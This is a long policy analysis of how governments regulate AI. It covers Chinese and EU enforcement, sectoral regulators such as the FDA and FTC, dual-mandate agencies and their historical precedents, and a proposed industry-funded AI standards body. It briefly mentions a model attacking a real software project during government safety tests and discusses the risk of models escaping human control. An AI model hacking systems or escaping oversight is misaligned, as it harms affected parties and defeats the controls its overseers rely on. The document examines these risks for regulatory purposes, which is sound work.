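The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to hack computers, help make weapons or escape human control. A voluntary framework from a standards committee, updated in 2025, does discuss loss of control, but a company can register without passing a test for that risk. CAISI found security flaws in models from DeepSeek, whose public chatbot is subject to these rules. A government can therefore inspect every public chatbot and still miss the dangers that AISI looks for.

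The Cyberspace Administration issued the measures jointly with six other bodies: the economic planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. Each supervises AI within its own field, so authority over AI in China is less concentrated than it appears from the single registration system. The measures exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. They would probably not cover an agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory before release, much as the European rules may not cover OpenAI and Anthropic.

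### What binding power has changed

Companies have changed some of their practices to comply with the European law. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to offer a tool for detecting its watermarked text, and that OpenAI was publishing summaries of its training data and embedding signals that identify AI-generated content. Google and Meta said they would adopt and develop watermarking tools, and Microsoft changed its internal governance and risk management. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on labelling AI content. These steps could reduce deception, but they do little to address the risk from models that can break into networks.

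Most large developers also signed the separate code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused, and X signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Tech Policy Press. Both must still obey the Act. Whether the Office accepts Meta's alternative evidence will be a good test of how strict it intends to be.

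The training-data summaries give a rough idea of how much the enforcement powers add to the law. Developers had a duty to publish them from August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations for the first year. According to Euractiv, many developers published only sketchy information or none. The Commission could not make formal demands until its powers took effect, and it then sent them within about three weeks.

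This is close to the before-and-after test that researchers would want. The Office's power to enforce the main duties on developers changed in August 2026, while the duties themselves and the Office's place in the Commission stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because the summer's incidents gave the Office a stronger reason to act and some developers had been preparing for the date. But the Office's institutional form did not change, so it cannot explain any difference between the two periods.

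OpenAI and Anthropic have also replied to the Commission's questions about the incidents. In Canada, two months after OpenAI's chief executive had promised to cooperate, Solomon's technical staff were still negotiating over what the company would show them. A Canadian minister with a power like Article 91 could have set a deadline, and without that power the AI Office would also have had to negotiate. The US Commerce Department was not an AI regulator and had no AI law, but it got two models taken offline in an evening because it had a legal power and was willing to use it.

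There is no sign so far that the AI Office has caused a developer to delay, repair or withdraw a frontier model. The companies may have improved their containment since July because they expected questions from the Commission, but they had plenty of other reasons, including lawsuits and embarrassment. The Commission has asked them what they changed, and their replies could help show why they changed it, if the Commission publishes them.

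Institutional form probably matters more to how a regulator uses its powers. The Cyberspace Administration controlled online content before it regulated AI, and it tests models mostly for forbidden content. The AI Office has a safety unit with cybersecurity specialists, and some of the Office's first questions were about stolen models and outside testers. But the Office needs politicians to approve its hardest decisions and has few people to check what companies tell it.

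In November several civil society groups, with researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to deal with both problems, according to Uuk. They want the Commission to go beyond requests and be ready to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check the computing power and test results that developers report, because the strictest duties in the Act still depend on developers' own declarations.

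## Sectoral regulators and the gaps between them

Most governments have no equivalent of the EU's AI Office and leave AI to existing regulators. Under this sectoral model, the banking regulator oversees banks that use AI, and the medical-device regulator oversees companies that sell medical software. The model also includes consumer, competition and data protection authorities, which work across industries. Each of these deals with one kind of harm and mostly applies older law.

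### One medical device, from application to recall

Suppose a company makes a program that reads head scans and alerts a hospital's stroke team to a likely clot. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate it, because the law defines a medical device largely by its maker's intended use, which here is diagnosis.

The company first has to establish the program's risk class. Software like this usually falls in the middle of three classes, so the company has to show that its product is about as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. If no similar device exists, the company can ask the FDA to create a new category. The riskiest devices need full approval, which requires much stronger evidence. In its application, the company describes the program's intended use and reports test results, such as how many strokes the program detected and how many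 false alarms it raised. FDA reviewers can ask for more data before they decide.

After the sale, the company has to report deaths and serious injuries that the program may have contributed to, usually within 30 days. The FDA can inspect the company and, if the danger is serious enough, order a recall. A major change to the program normally needs a new application, but the FDA can approve a plan for changes in advance to let the company retrain the program within agreed limits.

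This works because the product has one stated purpose, changes in ways the FDA can follow, and comes from a company the FDA can hold responsible. General-purpose models make these conditions harder to meet. If the company built its program on another firm's model, that firm could update the model without asking the FDA, whose powers apply mainly to the device maker. If a doctor uploads the same scan to an ordinary chatbot, the FDA may have no medical device to review, because the chatbot's developer never offered it for diagnosing strokes.

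In a discussion paper issued on 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper rates a device on how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A tool that explains a leaflet to a patient would rate low on both, and one that could order drugs by itself would rate high. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

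The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that they came from patients, health-care providers and device companies. Some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and expect confusion between regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. American states license doctors, so a program good enough to act as one might come under both the FDA and a state medical board, or each regulator might leave it to the other.

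The FDA's staff already know how to judge a diagnostic test, a skill no AI institute could learn quickly. But the agency is moving more slowly than the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models in September, while the FDA was still collecting comments on a non-binding paper.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written

The broadest evidence on how common this approach is comes from an August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues of twenty "middle powers", which have no frontier developer of their own but matter as markets or rule-makers. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They accepted only original texts and used an eight-step test to decide whether each one concerned general-purpose AI or a risk specific to it.

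The researchers took the texts that passed and extracted the provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating AI, prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They coded who had to act and how binding the duty was. They recorded a provision as absent only after completing a search, and asked outside experts to check the findings for each jurisdiction.

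This produced 101 instruments (laws, guidance, strategies and bills) with 382 provisions. About a quarter of the instruments (25) governed a single sector, and they contained about a quarter of the provisions (97). These 25 instruments came from ten jurisdictions. Finance had the most provisions, with 21, followed by digital services with 17. Health had only eight, all from Singapore.

These figures probably understate the role of sectoral regulators. A medicines regulator that applies its old device law to a new AI product may publish nothing about general-purpose AI, in which case the figures would not include it. The sample also leaves out the United States, where existing agencies handle much of AI regulation.

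The study's count omits its most striking example of sectoral influence, a recommendation on AI transparency from Chile's national consumer agency. The only Chilean instrument counted is a bill that has not passed. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that industry resisted the recommendation at first, but that chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. If the expert is right, the agency changed what companies do without the backing of an AI law.

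This account comes from one anonymous expert, and the companies may have had other reasons for adding the labels, such as foreign disclosure rules or their suppliers' default settings. Archived copies of the websites could help settle this by showing whether the labels appeared soon after the recommendation and whether shops in neighbouring Peru added them at the same time. The expert also thought that sectoral authorities could keep up with the technology better than a legislature, but accepted that rules made this way are less democratic.

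Financial regulators get similar results for a clearer reason. None of the five financial-sector instruments in the study is a statute, but a regulator's enforcement powers back 15 of their 21 provisions. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect the supervisor to ask about it at their next meeting, and the supervisor may also control the bank's licence.

The weakness of sectoral regulation is its limited reach. Only 25 of the 97 sectoral provisions apply to AI providers, and just four call for an evaluation of the general-purpose model itself. Three of those are from Singapore and one is from Britain's competition authority, and none is enforceable. Schwab and colleagues found that every enforceable sectoral provision applied to systems already running inside a supervised organisation.

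### Britain's existing regulators

In January 2026 the British technology and business secretaries wrote to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on its progress every year, according to DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026). The regulators ranged from the medicines regulator to Natural England, which looks after wildlife and landscapes.

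Ministers wanted regulators to publish guidance on how existing rules apply to AI and to have approval processes that could handle AI products, according to MLex's *UK data, competition, financial watchdogs asked to publish AI guidance* (2026). They also asked regulators to consider synthetic data, meaning artificial records that can stand in for real ones. These requests could help companies that want to use AI properly, but none of them deals with catching companies that don't.

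The list omits Ofcom, the communications regulator, although Ofcom enforces one of the few British laws with binding rules in this area. Schwab and colleagues found 44 relevant British provisions, of which 12 were binding. All 12 are in the Online Safety Act 2023 or the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. The Online Safety Act helped the government in its dispute with X because X runs an online platform. A developer that sold its model only to other software companies might fall outside the act.

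"We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", a government spokesperson said in September, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive conduct, so it needs no new law to punish false claims about AI. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders that require Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. The agency alleged that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". For this ordinary consumer protection case, the agency needed few, if any, experts on frontier models.

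The FTC's investigation of the leading developers is more ambitious. At the end of September, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it covered OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which tests models. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

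The FTC, whose founding statute dates from 1914, was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic at almost the same time as the EU's AI Office. The AI Office can order changes because a model is dangerous, but the FTC has to show that a company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, which is presumably why it also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC may find it hard to build a case if a model hacks a website during a test and its developer never told customers that this couldn't happen.

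Even so, Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to changes in the design of its models. A consumer regulator can therefore sometimes influence the model as well as the advertising. Anthropic also told investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government. The FTC's law is broad enough to leave the agency a lot of choice about whom to pursue, although OpenAI received a demand for documents on the same day.

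The FTC can also use its broad powers against other regulators' AI rules. In July it proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The concern is with undisclosed changes, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), so a developer could probably protect itself by telling users. But a company that changed outputs to obey a state law without telling users could still get into trouble with the FTC.

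The states have their own consumer laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### What falls between regulators

Hospitals, banks and schools can all use the same general-purpose model, and each sector's regulator sees only part of what it does. Sometimes a single product has too many regulators. *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that an AI shopping assistant could raise concerns for four British authorities at once by mishandling personal data, giving financial advice, showing harmful content and misleading the customer. None of the four is responsible for the underlying model.

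Other risks arise before any sector is involved. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous whatever industry the victim is in. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's tests in July, and it is hard to see which sectoral regulator anyone would have been required to notify, because existing reporting duties cover only the events they were written for.

Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition on offensive cyber capabilities in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only one concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other prohibitions may exist in defence and national-security rules, which they did not cover, but a sectoral regulator would not enforce those.

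Some problems become visible only when someone adds up cases from different sectors. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a flaw in a popular model causes four serious errors each in medicine, lending, schools and insurance, and that each sector's regulator opens an investigation after ten. There would be sixteen serious errors in total, but no regulator would be investigating. No instrument in the study assigns a body to combine such reports across models and sectors. Even the EU's system, the most complete in the sample, covers one provider at a time.

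### The case for regulating use

Defenders of the sectoral model reply that most harm today occurs when people use AI, and that sectoral regulators know those uses best. For example, whether a stroke-detection program raises too many false alarms depends on what a hospital does when the alarm goes off, which an expert in testing frontier models would probably not know.

Existing law is also stronger on uses than on capabilities. Schwab and colleagues found that about half of the prohibitions on particular uses in their data were binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. They discuss Anton Leicht's argument that countries without a frontier developer can achieve most by governing how people deploy AI, because they cannot bind the American government or easily enforce rules against American companies.

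Sectoral regulators can also reduce the damage from models they don't control. British financial authorities issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience in 2026. A bank with better defences is safer whichever model an attacker uses, including an open model that nobody can recall. However, banks depend on code from the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software, and those volunteers have no supervisor to give them such advice.

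The strength of this reply depends on how bad the rare cases are. Suppose that 95 of every 100 harmful incidents happen in regulated uses and do one unit of damage each, while the other five do 100 units each. Sectoral regulators would then cover 95% of the incidents but only 16% of the damage. If the other five did two units each, the regulators would cover 90% of the damage. Both sets of figures are made up, but the disagreement is largely about which is closer to the truth.

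AISI concluded that its own accident caused no real-world harm, which fits the milder assumption. But models have since become much better at breaking into networks, so past incidents may be a poor guide. A government can also test a model's capabilities before release, whereas a ban on a use takes effect only once somebody has misused the model.

### Forums, shared staff and central units

Britain's main attempt to close the gaps is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which began in July 2020. It brings together the regulators for competition, finance, personal data and communications. Membership is voluntary (DRCF, 2026). The forum is not a separate legal entity, according to its *Call for Views*, so any investigation or fine has to come from one of the members.

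In 2026 the forum concentrated on personal AI agents, which can shop or manage money on a user's behalf. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* examined the technology in March. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explained how existing law applies to these agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter telling ministers what the four regulators expect of companies that launch such agents.

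Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the letter's complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". This is modest evidence that the forum works, because the four regulators probably had to share information to notice the inconsistency. It is also evidence of the forum's limits, because after six years of cooperation they were still asking companies to talk to all of them.

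Loosemore points out another gap. The four regulators mainly protect consumers, and he knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on agents that use public services on someone's behalf. The letter went to four ministers (the chancellor, the culture and business secretaries, and the AI minister), so responsibility is also divided above the regulators.

The forum also includes only three of the 19 regulators that received the January letter, and the medicines regulator is not a member. A useful test will be whether companies that launch agents in 2027 approach all four members beforehand. Whether fewer customers are harmed would matter more, but it will be much harder to measure.

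A shared technical team would address a different weakness, the shortage of experts. Ireland's National AI Office is meant to work this way, but it is too new to have much of a record. In Britain, AISI has the experts but works mainly on frontier models, and any time its staff spent on a hospital product would be taken from that work.

A central support unit could look for risks that no regulator has noticed. The British government's 2023 plan for AI regulation included such functions. Schwab and colleagues found ten British provisions under which public bodies assess AI's systemic risks themselves, a third of all such provisions in their sample. Many set up risk registers, coordination centres or monitoring. But none requires developers to do anything before releasing a model, so a unit that found a gap would have to persuade someone else to fill it.

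An easier remedy is to change which events trigger existing reporting duties. Israel's authority on money laundering has told the organisations that report to it to file a report when generative AI or a deepfake raises suspicion. India's cybersecurity agency has included AI-assisted attacks among the events that organisations must report within six hours. South Korea's financial guidelines ask companies to report an AI incident that might become systemic even before it happens, although the guidelines are voluntary. These changes use channels that already work, but they reach only the organisations that already report to those authorities.

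The British government may be preparing to go further. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical comment piece, in October it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power would cover cyber risks before any sector was involved, which none of the other British remedies does. Unlike the compulsory testing that Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected in December, it would not require developers to submit every model, and the government could choose when to use it. If Parliament passes the clause, the government will still need a way to tell the medicines regulator when a test finds a flaw in a model that hospitals use.

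## Promoting and policing AI in the same body

South Korea's science ministry has a dual mandate. It must build up the country's AI industry and punish companies that break the national AI law. The European AI Office also has a dual mandate, to promote AI and enforce the AI Act.

A conflict between promoting and policing AI can arise without capture, the bending of a body's decisions towards the industry it oversees, though critics often call the conflict itself capture. A ministry may put growth first because voters want jobs, even if no company has asked it to. Capture can also occur in an agency with no duty to promote anything, if it relies so heavily on companies for information that it comes to see the risks as they do.

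### Three problems that people call capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation, for instance to keep out competitors, and that the resulting rules mostly serve them. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard for claims of capture, requiring evidence that regulation has repeatedly departed from the public interest and that the industry's own actions caused this. Many complaints about AI bodies would not meet that standard, because they combine three problems with different causes.

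A growth-first mandate comes from ministers or legislators and appears in statutes, job descriptions and the targets superiors use to judge officials. The best evidence of its effect would be decisions on which safety staff and growth staff gave conflicting recommendations. If officials chose growth even when companies had no preference, the mandate would be the likely cause.

Dependence on industry for knowledge and staff is harder to see. Officials who cannot check a company's claims have little choice but to accept them, and those who hope to work for the company may not want to check. Researchers could count how many of a body's findings come from its own tests, and examine whether its conclusions get harsher once it has its own tools. They could also examine whether officials treat former employers more leniently than other companies.

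Lobbying is a direct request for a particular decision. To show that it worked, researchers need records of who met whom and drafts from before and after the meeting. They also need to show that the decision changed in the direction the company wanted and that no new evidence explains the change. A meeting alone proves little, because regulators have to talk to companies and companies are sometimes right. The American early-access order of June 2026 comes close to meeting this standard, because officials cut the review period after some in the industry had asked for a shorter one.

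Splitting a body that both promotes and polices AI gives the safety half its own mandate. But that half may keep the same staff, who still cannot check what companies tell them, and lobbyists can approach both halves.

### Why growth might crowd out safety

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how a conscientious employee can neglect part of a job. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores might spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. A ministry could neglect safety in the same way, because it can count new data centres but not the attacks it prevented.

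In a simple version of their model, an official chooses how much effort to put into growth (e1) and safety (e2), and maximises:

b1·e1 + b2·e2 − (e1 + e2)²/2

Here b1 and b2 are the rewards for each unit of effort, such as praise, promotion or a bigger budget. The last term is the burden of that effort on the official. It depends only on total effort, and each extra unit adds more to it than the one before.

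Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official earns a reward of 3 for each unit of effort spent on growth and 1 for each unit spent on safety. Effort is equally burdensome on either task, so the official does best by spending all of it on growth. The official stops at 3 units, where the burden of a little more effort would equal the reward for it. Moving one of those units to safety would reduce the reward by 2 without reducing the burden. The official therefore does no safety work, even though it is rewarded.

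If a separate body handles safety and its officials also get a reward of 1 for each unit, they maximise e2 − e2²/2 and supply 1 unit, while the growth body still supplies 3. The government has to pay for a second staff, but the extra people don't fully explain the improvement. If it had hired them into the original body on the original terms, they too would have worked on growth.

A government could keep one body and change the rewards instead. Raising the reward for safety from 1 to 2.5 would achieve nothing, because the reward for growth would still be higher. Cutting the reward for growth to 1 would make the official willing to divide the work as instructed, but total effort would fall to 1 unit. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. With such a bonus, the builder might hurry and neglect details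 the owner cannot easily check.

The paper finds that an employer who can divide many tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. The employer can then strongly reward the measurable work without drawing anyone away from the rest. This favours giving growth and safety to separate bodies, but it assumes that the employer wants both. If the head of government does not reward safety, a separate safety body has no effect in this model.

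The result reverses if doing one task makes the other easier. Suppose the cost of effort is e1²/2 + e2²/2 − e1·e2/2, where the last term is the reduction from doing both. With the same rewards, the official chooses about 4.7 units of growth and 3.3 of safety. A separate safety body would get no such reduction and would supply only 1 unit, so splitting the body would reduce safety work by 70%. Giving the official a bigger reward for growth would also increase safety effort.

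| How the tasks affect each other's cost | Safety effort in a joint body | Safety effort in a separate body |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other more expensive | 0 | 1 |
| No effect | 1 | 1 |
| Each makes the other cheaper | 3.3 | 1 |

Both cases probably occur in AI policy. Engineers who help a hospital install a model see how it fails, and Inspect, AISI's testing software, can measure useful abilities as well as dangerous ones. Technical staff may therefore do better safety work if they also help people use AI. But a minister who spends an hour persuading a company to build a data centre can't spend that hour questioning it about an accident.

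Deciding whether to delay a model is harder still, because more safety can directly mean less growth. The argument for separating promotion from policing therefore applies much more strongly to the people who make that decision than to the engineers who advise them.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to regulate its safety. By the early 1970s, some of the commission's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the industry expected. Congress voted in October 1974 to abolish the commission. On 19 January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while a separate agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over research and development.

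Four years later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the NRC. This is not very surprising, since the regulatory staff had come from the old commission. The NRC then demanded better operator training and control rooms. Those changes followed the accident, so they are poor evidence of what the split achieved.

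Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that a body responsible only for safety has no reason to care about the benefits of a reactor it delays. Congress partly accepted this in 2024, when it required the NRC to include in its mission statement a commitment not to limit the use of nuclear energy unnecessarily. An AI regulator with no growth duty could face the same complaint, particularly if its delays kept useful medical tools off the market.

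### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department from 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and inspected the rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

Investigators found all three problems at the agency. A presidential commission concluded that raising revenue had taken priority over safety, and that inspectors lacked the training to judge deepwater drilling. The department's inspector general had also found that staff at a Louisiana office accepted gifts from oil companies, including sports tickets. The gifts are evidence of improper influence, but they don't prove that the gifts caused the explosion.

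Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of the Minerals Management Service in May 2010. The department moved royalty collection to a new office that October, and a year later it divided leasing and safety between two new bureaus. Training inspectors took much longer than the reorganisation itself. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigations and enforcement. The safety bureau issued stricter rules on controlling wells that year, but the Trump administration loosened them in 2019.

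### Japan after Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the Japanese parliament set up its own commission to investigate. The commission reported in July 2012 that the power companies had captured their regulators. The companies knew more than the officials did, and had used this advantage and their lobbying to resist or delay safety rules.

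The government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The new authority is much more independent and sits under the environment ministry. Its founding law restricts staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In July 2013 it introduced tougher standards that also applied to existing reactors.

The regulator's decisions changed more clearly after this reform than after either of the American ones described above. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. The old agency would probably have found that very hard to do. But courts and local governments also kept reactors closed, and the public had become far less willing to accept risk. Japan changed the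 regulator's mandate, staffing rules and standards at almost the same time, so nobody can say how much the change of institution contributed.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the best counterexample. For decades it had to both promote American aviation and keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board, critics blamed the dual mandate. That October, Congress removed promotion from the FAA's main duties and made safety its highest priority, although the agency still had to encourage the development of aviation.

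Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft, under a system it adopted partly because it had too few experts. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about how MCAS worked. A House of Representatives committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

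Changing the mandate had not made the FAA any less dependent on Boeing. In December 2020 Congress tried to address that dependence more directly by giving the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf and requiring companies to disclose more about critical systems.

Flying in the United States also became far safer during the decades when the FAA had both duties. Few people investigate dual-mandate agencies that have had no disaster, so famous accidents make the arrangement look more dangerous than it is. The four cases suggest that a dual mandate can harm safety, but that removing it will improve safety less than hoped if the regulator still cannot check companies' claims. This is a concern for AI regulators because much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies.

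### A FINRA for AI

Some people would accept that dependence and try to make it useful. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation funded by the American brokerage firms it oversees. It can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

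Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how the AI version would work. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. Developers would voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for cyber, biological and other serious risks. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests that affect national security. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States. The rules could cover foreign and open models, but less capable models would be exempt. If necessary, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

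Companies would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and computing power. They would also help design the early tests. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

The proposal quickly won support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. The Trump administration was considering such a body, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have it working before the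 end of the year.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured a stronger body, a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The FAA delegated much of the 737 MAX's safety certification to Boeing, which suggests that the power to block releases would be much more useful if the agency could do its own tests.

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules properly. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. Labelling none is hard to defend, even though SLCG may be inclined to find fault because it advises law firms on securities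 cases.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, objected mainly to the voluntary phase. He understood the practical case for it but wanted a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. Hassabis offers no date, and it is unclear who would decide that the tests worked well enough. If the companies had a say, they could keep the scheme voluntary for years by finding faults in the tests.

### Who pays, and who has access

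The most detailed objections to the funding are in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. The three think a FINRA-style body could be reasonable, and that its detailed design matters more than its institutional form.

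They compare it with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated. A board with a majority of public representatives, like FINRA's, might not solve this, because they may have or develop conflicts of interest of their own. The board's priorities can then gradually move away from the public's.

The comparison is imperfect because a company that disliked its credit rating could go to another agency, whereas a compulsory AI body would have no competitor. But while participation was voluntary, a developer could leave. If five companies each paid $20 million of a $100 million budget, the staff would know, even without threats, that the body would lose a fifth of its funding and all access to a company's unreleased models if that company left.

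Nguyen and colleagues would separate the funding from the judgments. Only non-industry money would pay for writing the standards, and companies would fund shared testing equipment. Independent institutions would run the evaluations, perhaps combining the security expertise of an organisation like RAND with the civil-rights expertise of a non-profit like the Center for Democracy & Technology. Companies would also have to commit their money and models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The access agreements would cover unreleased models that the companies use internally.

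These are good answers to the problem of dependence, but they would be hard to put into practice. The companies' money is one of the plan's main attractions. Congress has given CAISI little funding, and a new standards body might have to compete for similarly small sums. Even a long contract would eventually end, and companies could become less cooperative, or testers less critical, as renewal approached.

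The article raises a security problem that FINRA never had. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would themselves be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues want rules set before the first such finding, under which ratings would be public, developers would receive confidential reports, and a small group of officials would see classified details. Without such rules, intelligence agencies might gradually classify most of the body's work. In June, CAISI lost permission to publish, which suggests this worry is realistic.

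### Private power and the Constitution

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about the body becoming powerful. A 1934 law let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, while the SEC kept the power to step in. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. Cato expects an AI body to drift towards federal control in the same way.

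Under the US Constitution, courts let private organisations help to regulate only if public officials keep the final authority. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA, a private regulator of brokers, probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would have similar power over a developer. The government would have to supervise it closely, and the reviews and appeals could remove the speed that made a private body attractive.

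Cato instead proposes several smaller private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field. One for cyber risks might answer to CISA and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would decide which models are covered and set minimum standards for the tests. The private bodies would do the research, testing and auditing. Decisions to punish a developer or block a model would stay with the government or take effect only after a quick official review.

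Keeping coercive decisions in public hands is the best part of this plan, and it fits the multitask argument. Dividing the testers is less appealing, because it would spread scarce specialists thinly, and CISA, after its staff losses, would be a weak supervisor. Cato also wants evaluators to compete. If developers could choose among them, an evaluator might attract customers by being lenient, which is the same problem as with credit ratings. Cato recognises the danger and relies on minimum federal standards to limit it. Letting the agency assign an evaluator to each model would be a stronger safeguard.

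Other critics disagree about whether government should take the lead. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies, but not as a replacement for public oversight. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. The events of summer 2026, when the rules changed with little public explanation, give Gadinis's concern some support. But a private body would still be open to a president's influence if it needed the president's support to survive.

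### From public oversight to an industry body

Government officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By 24 September the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

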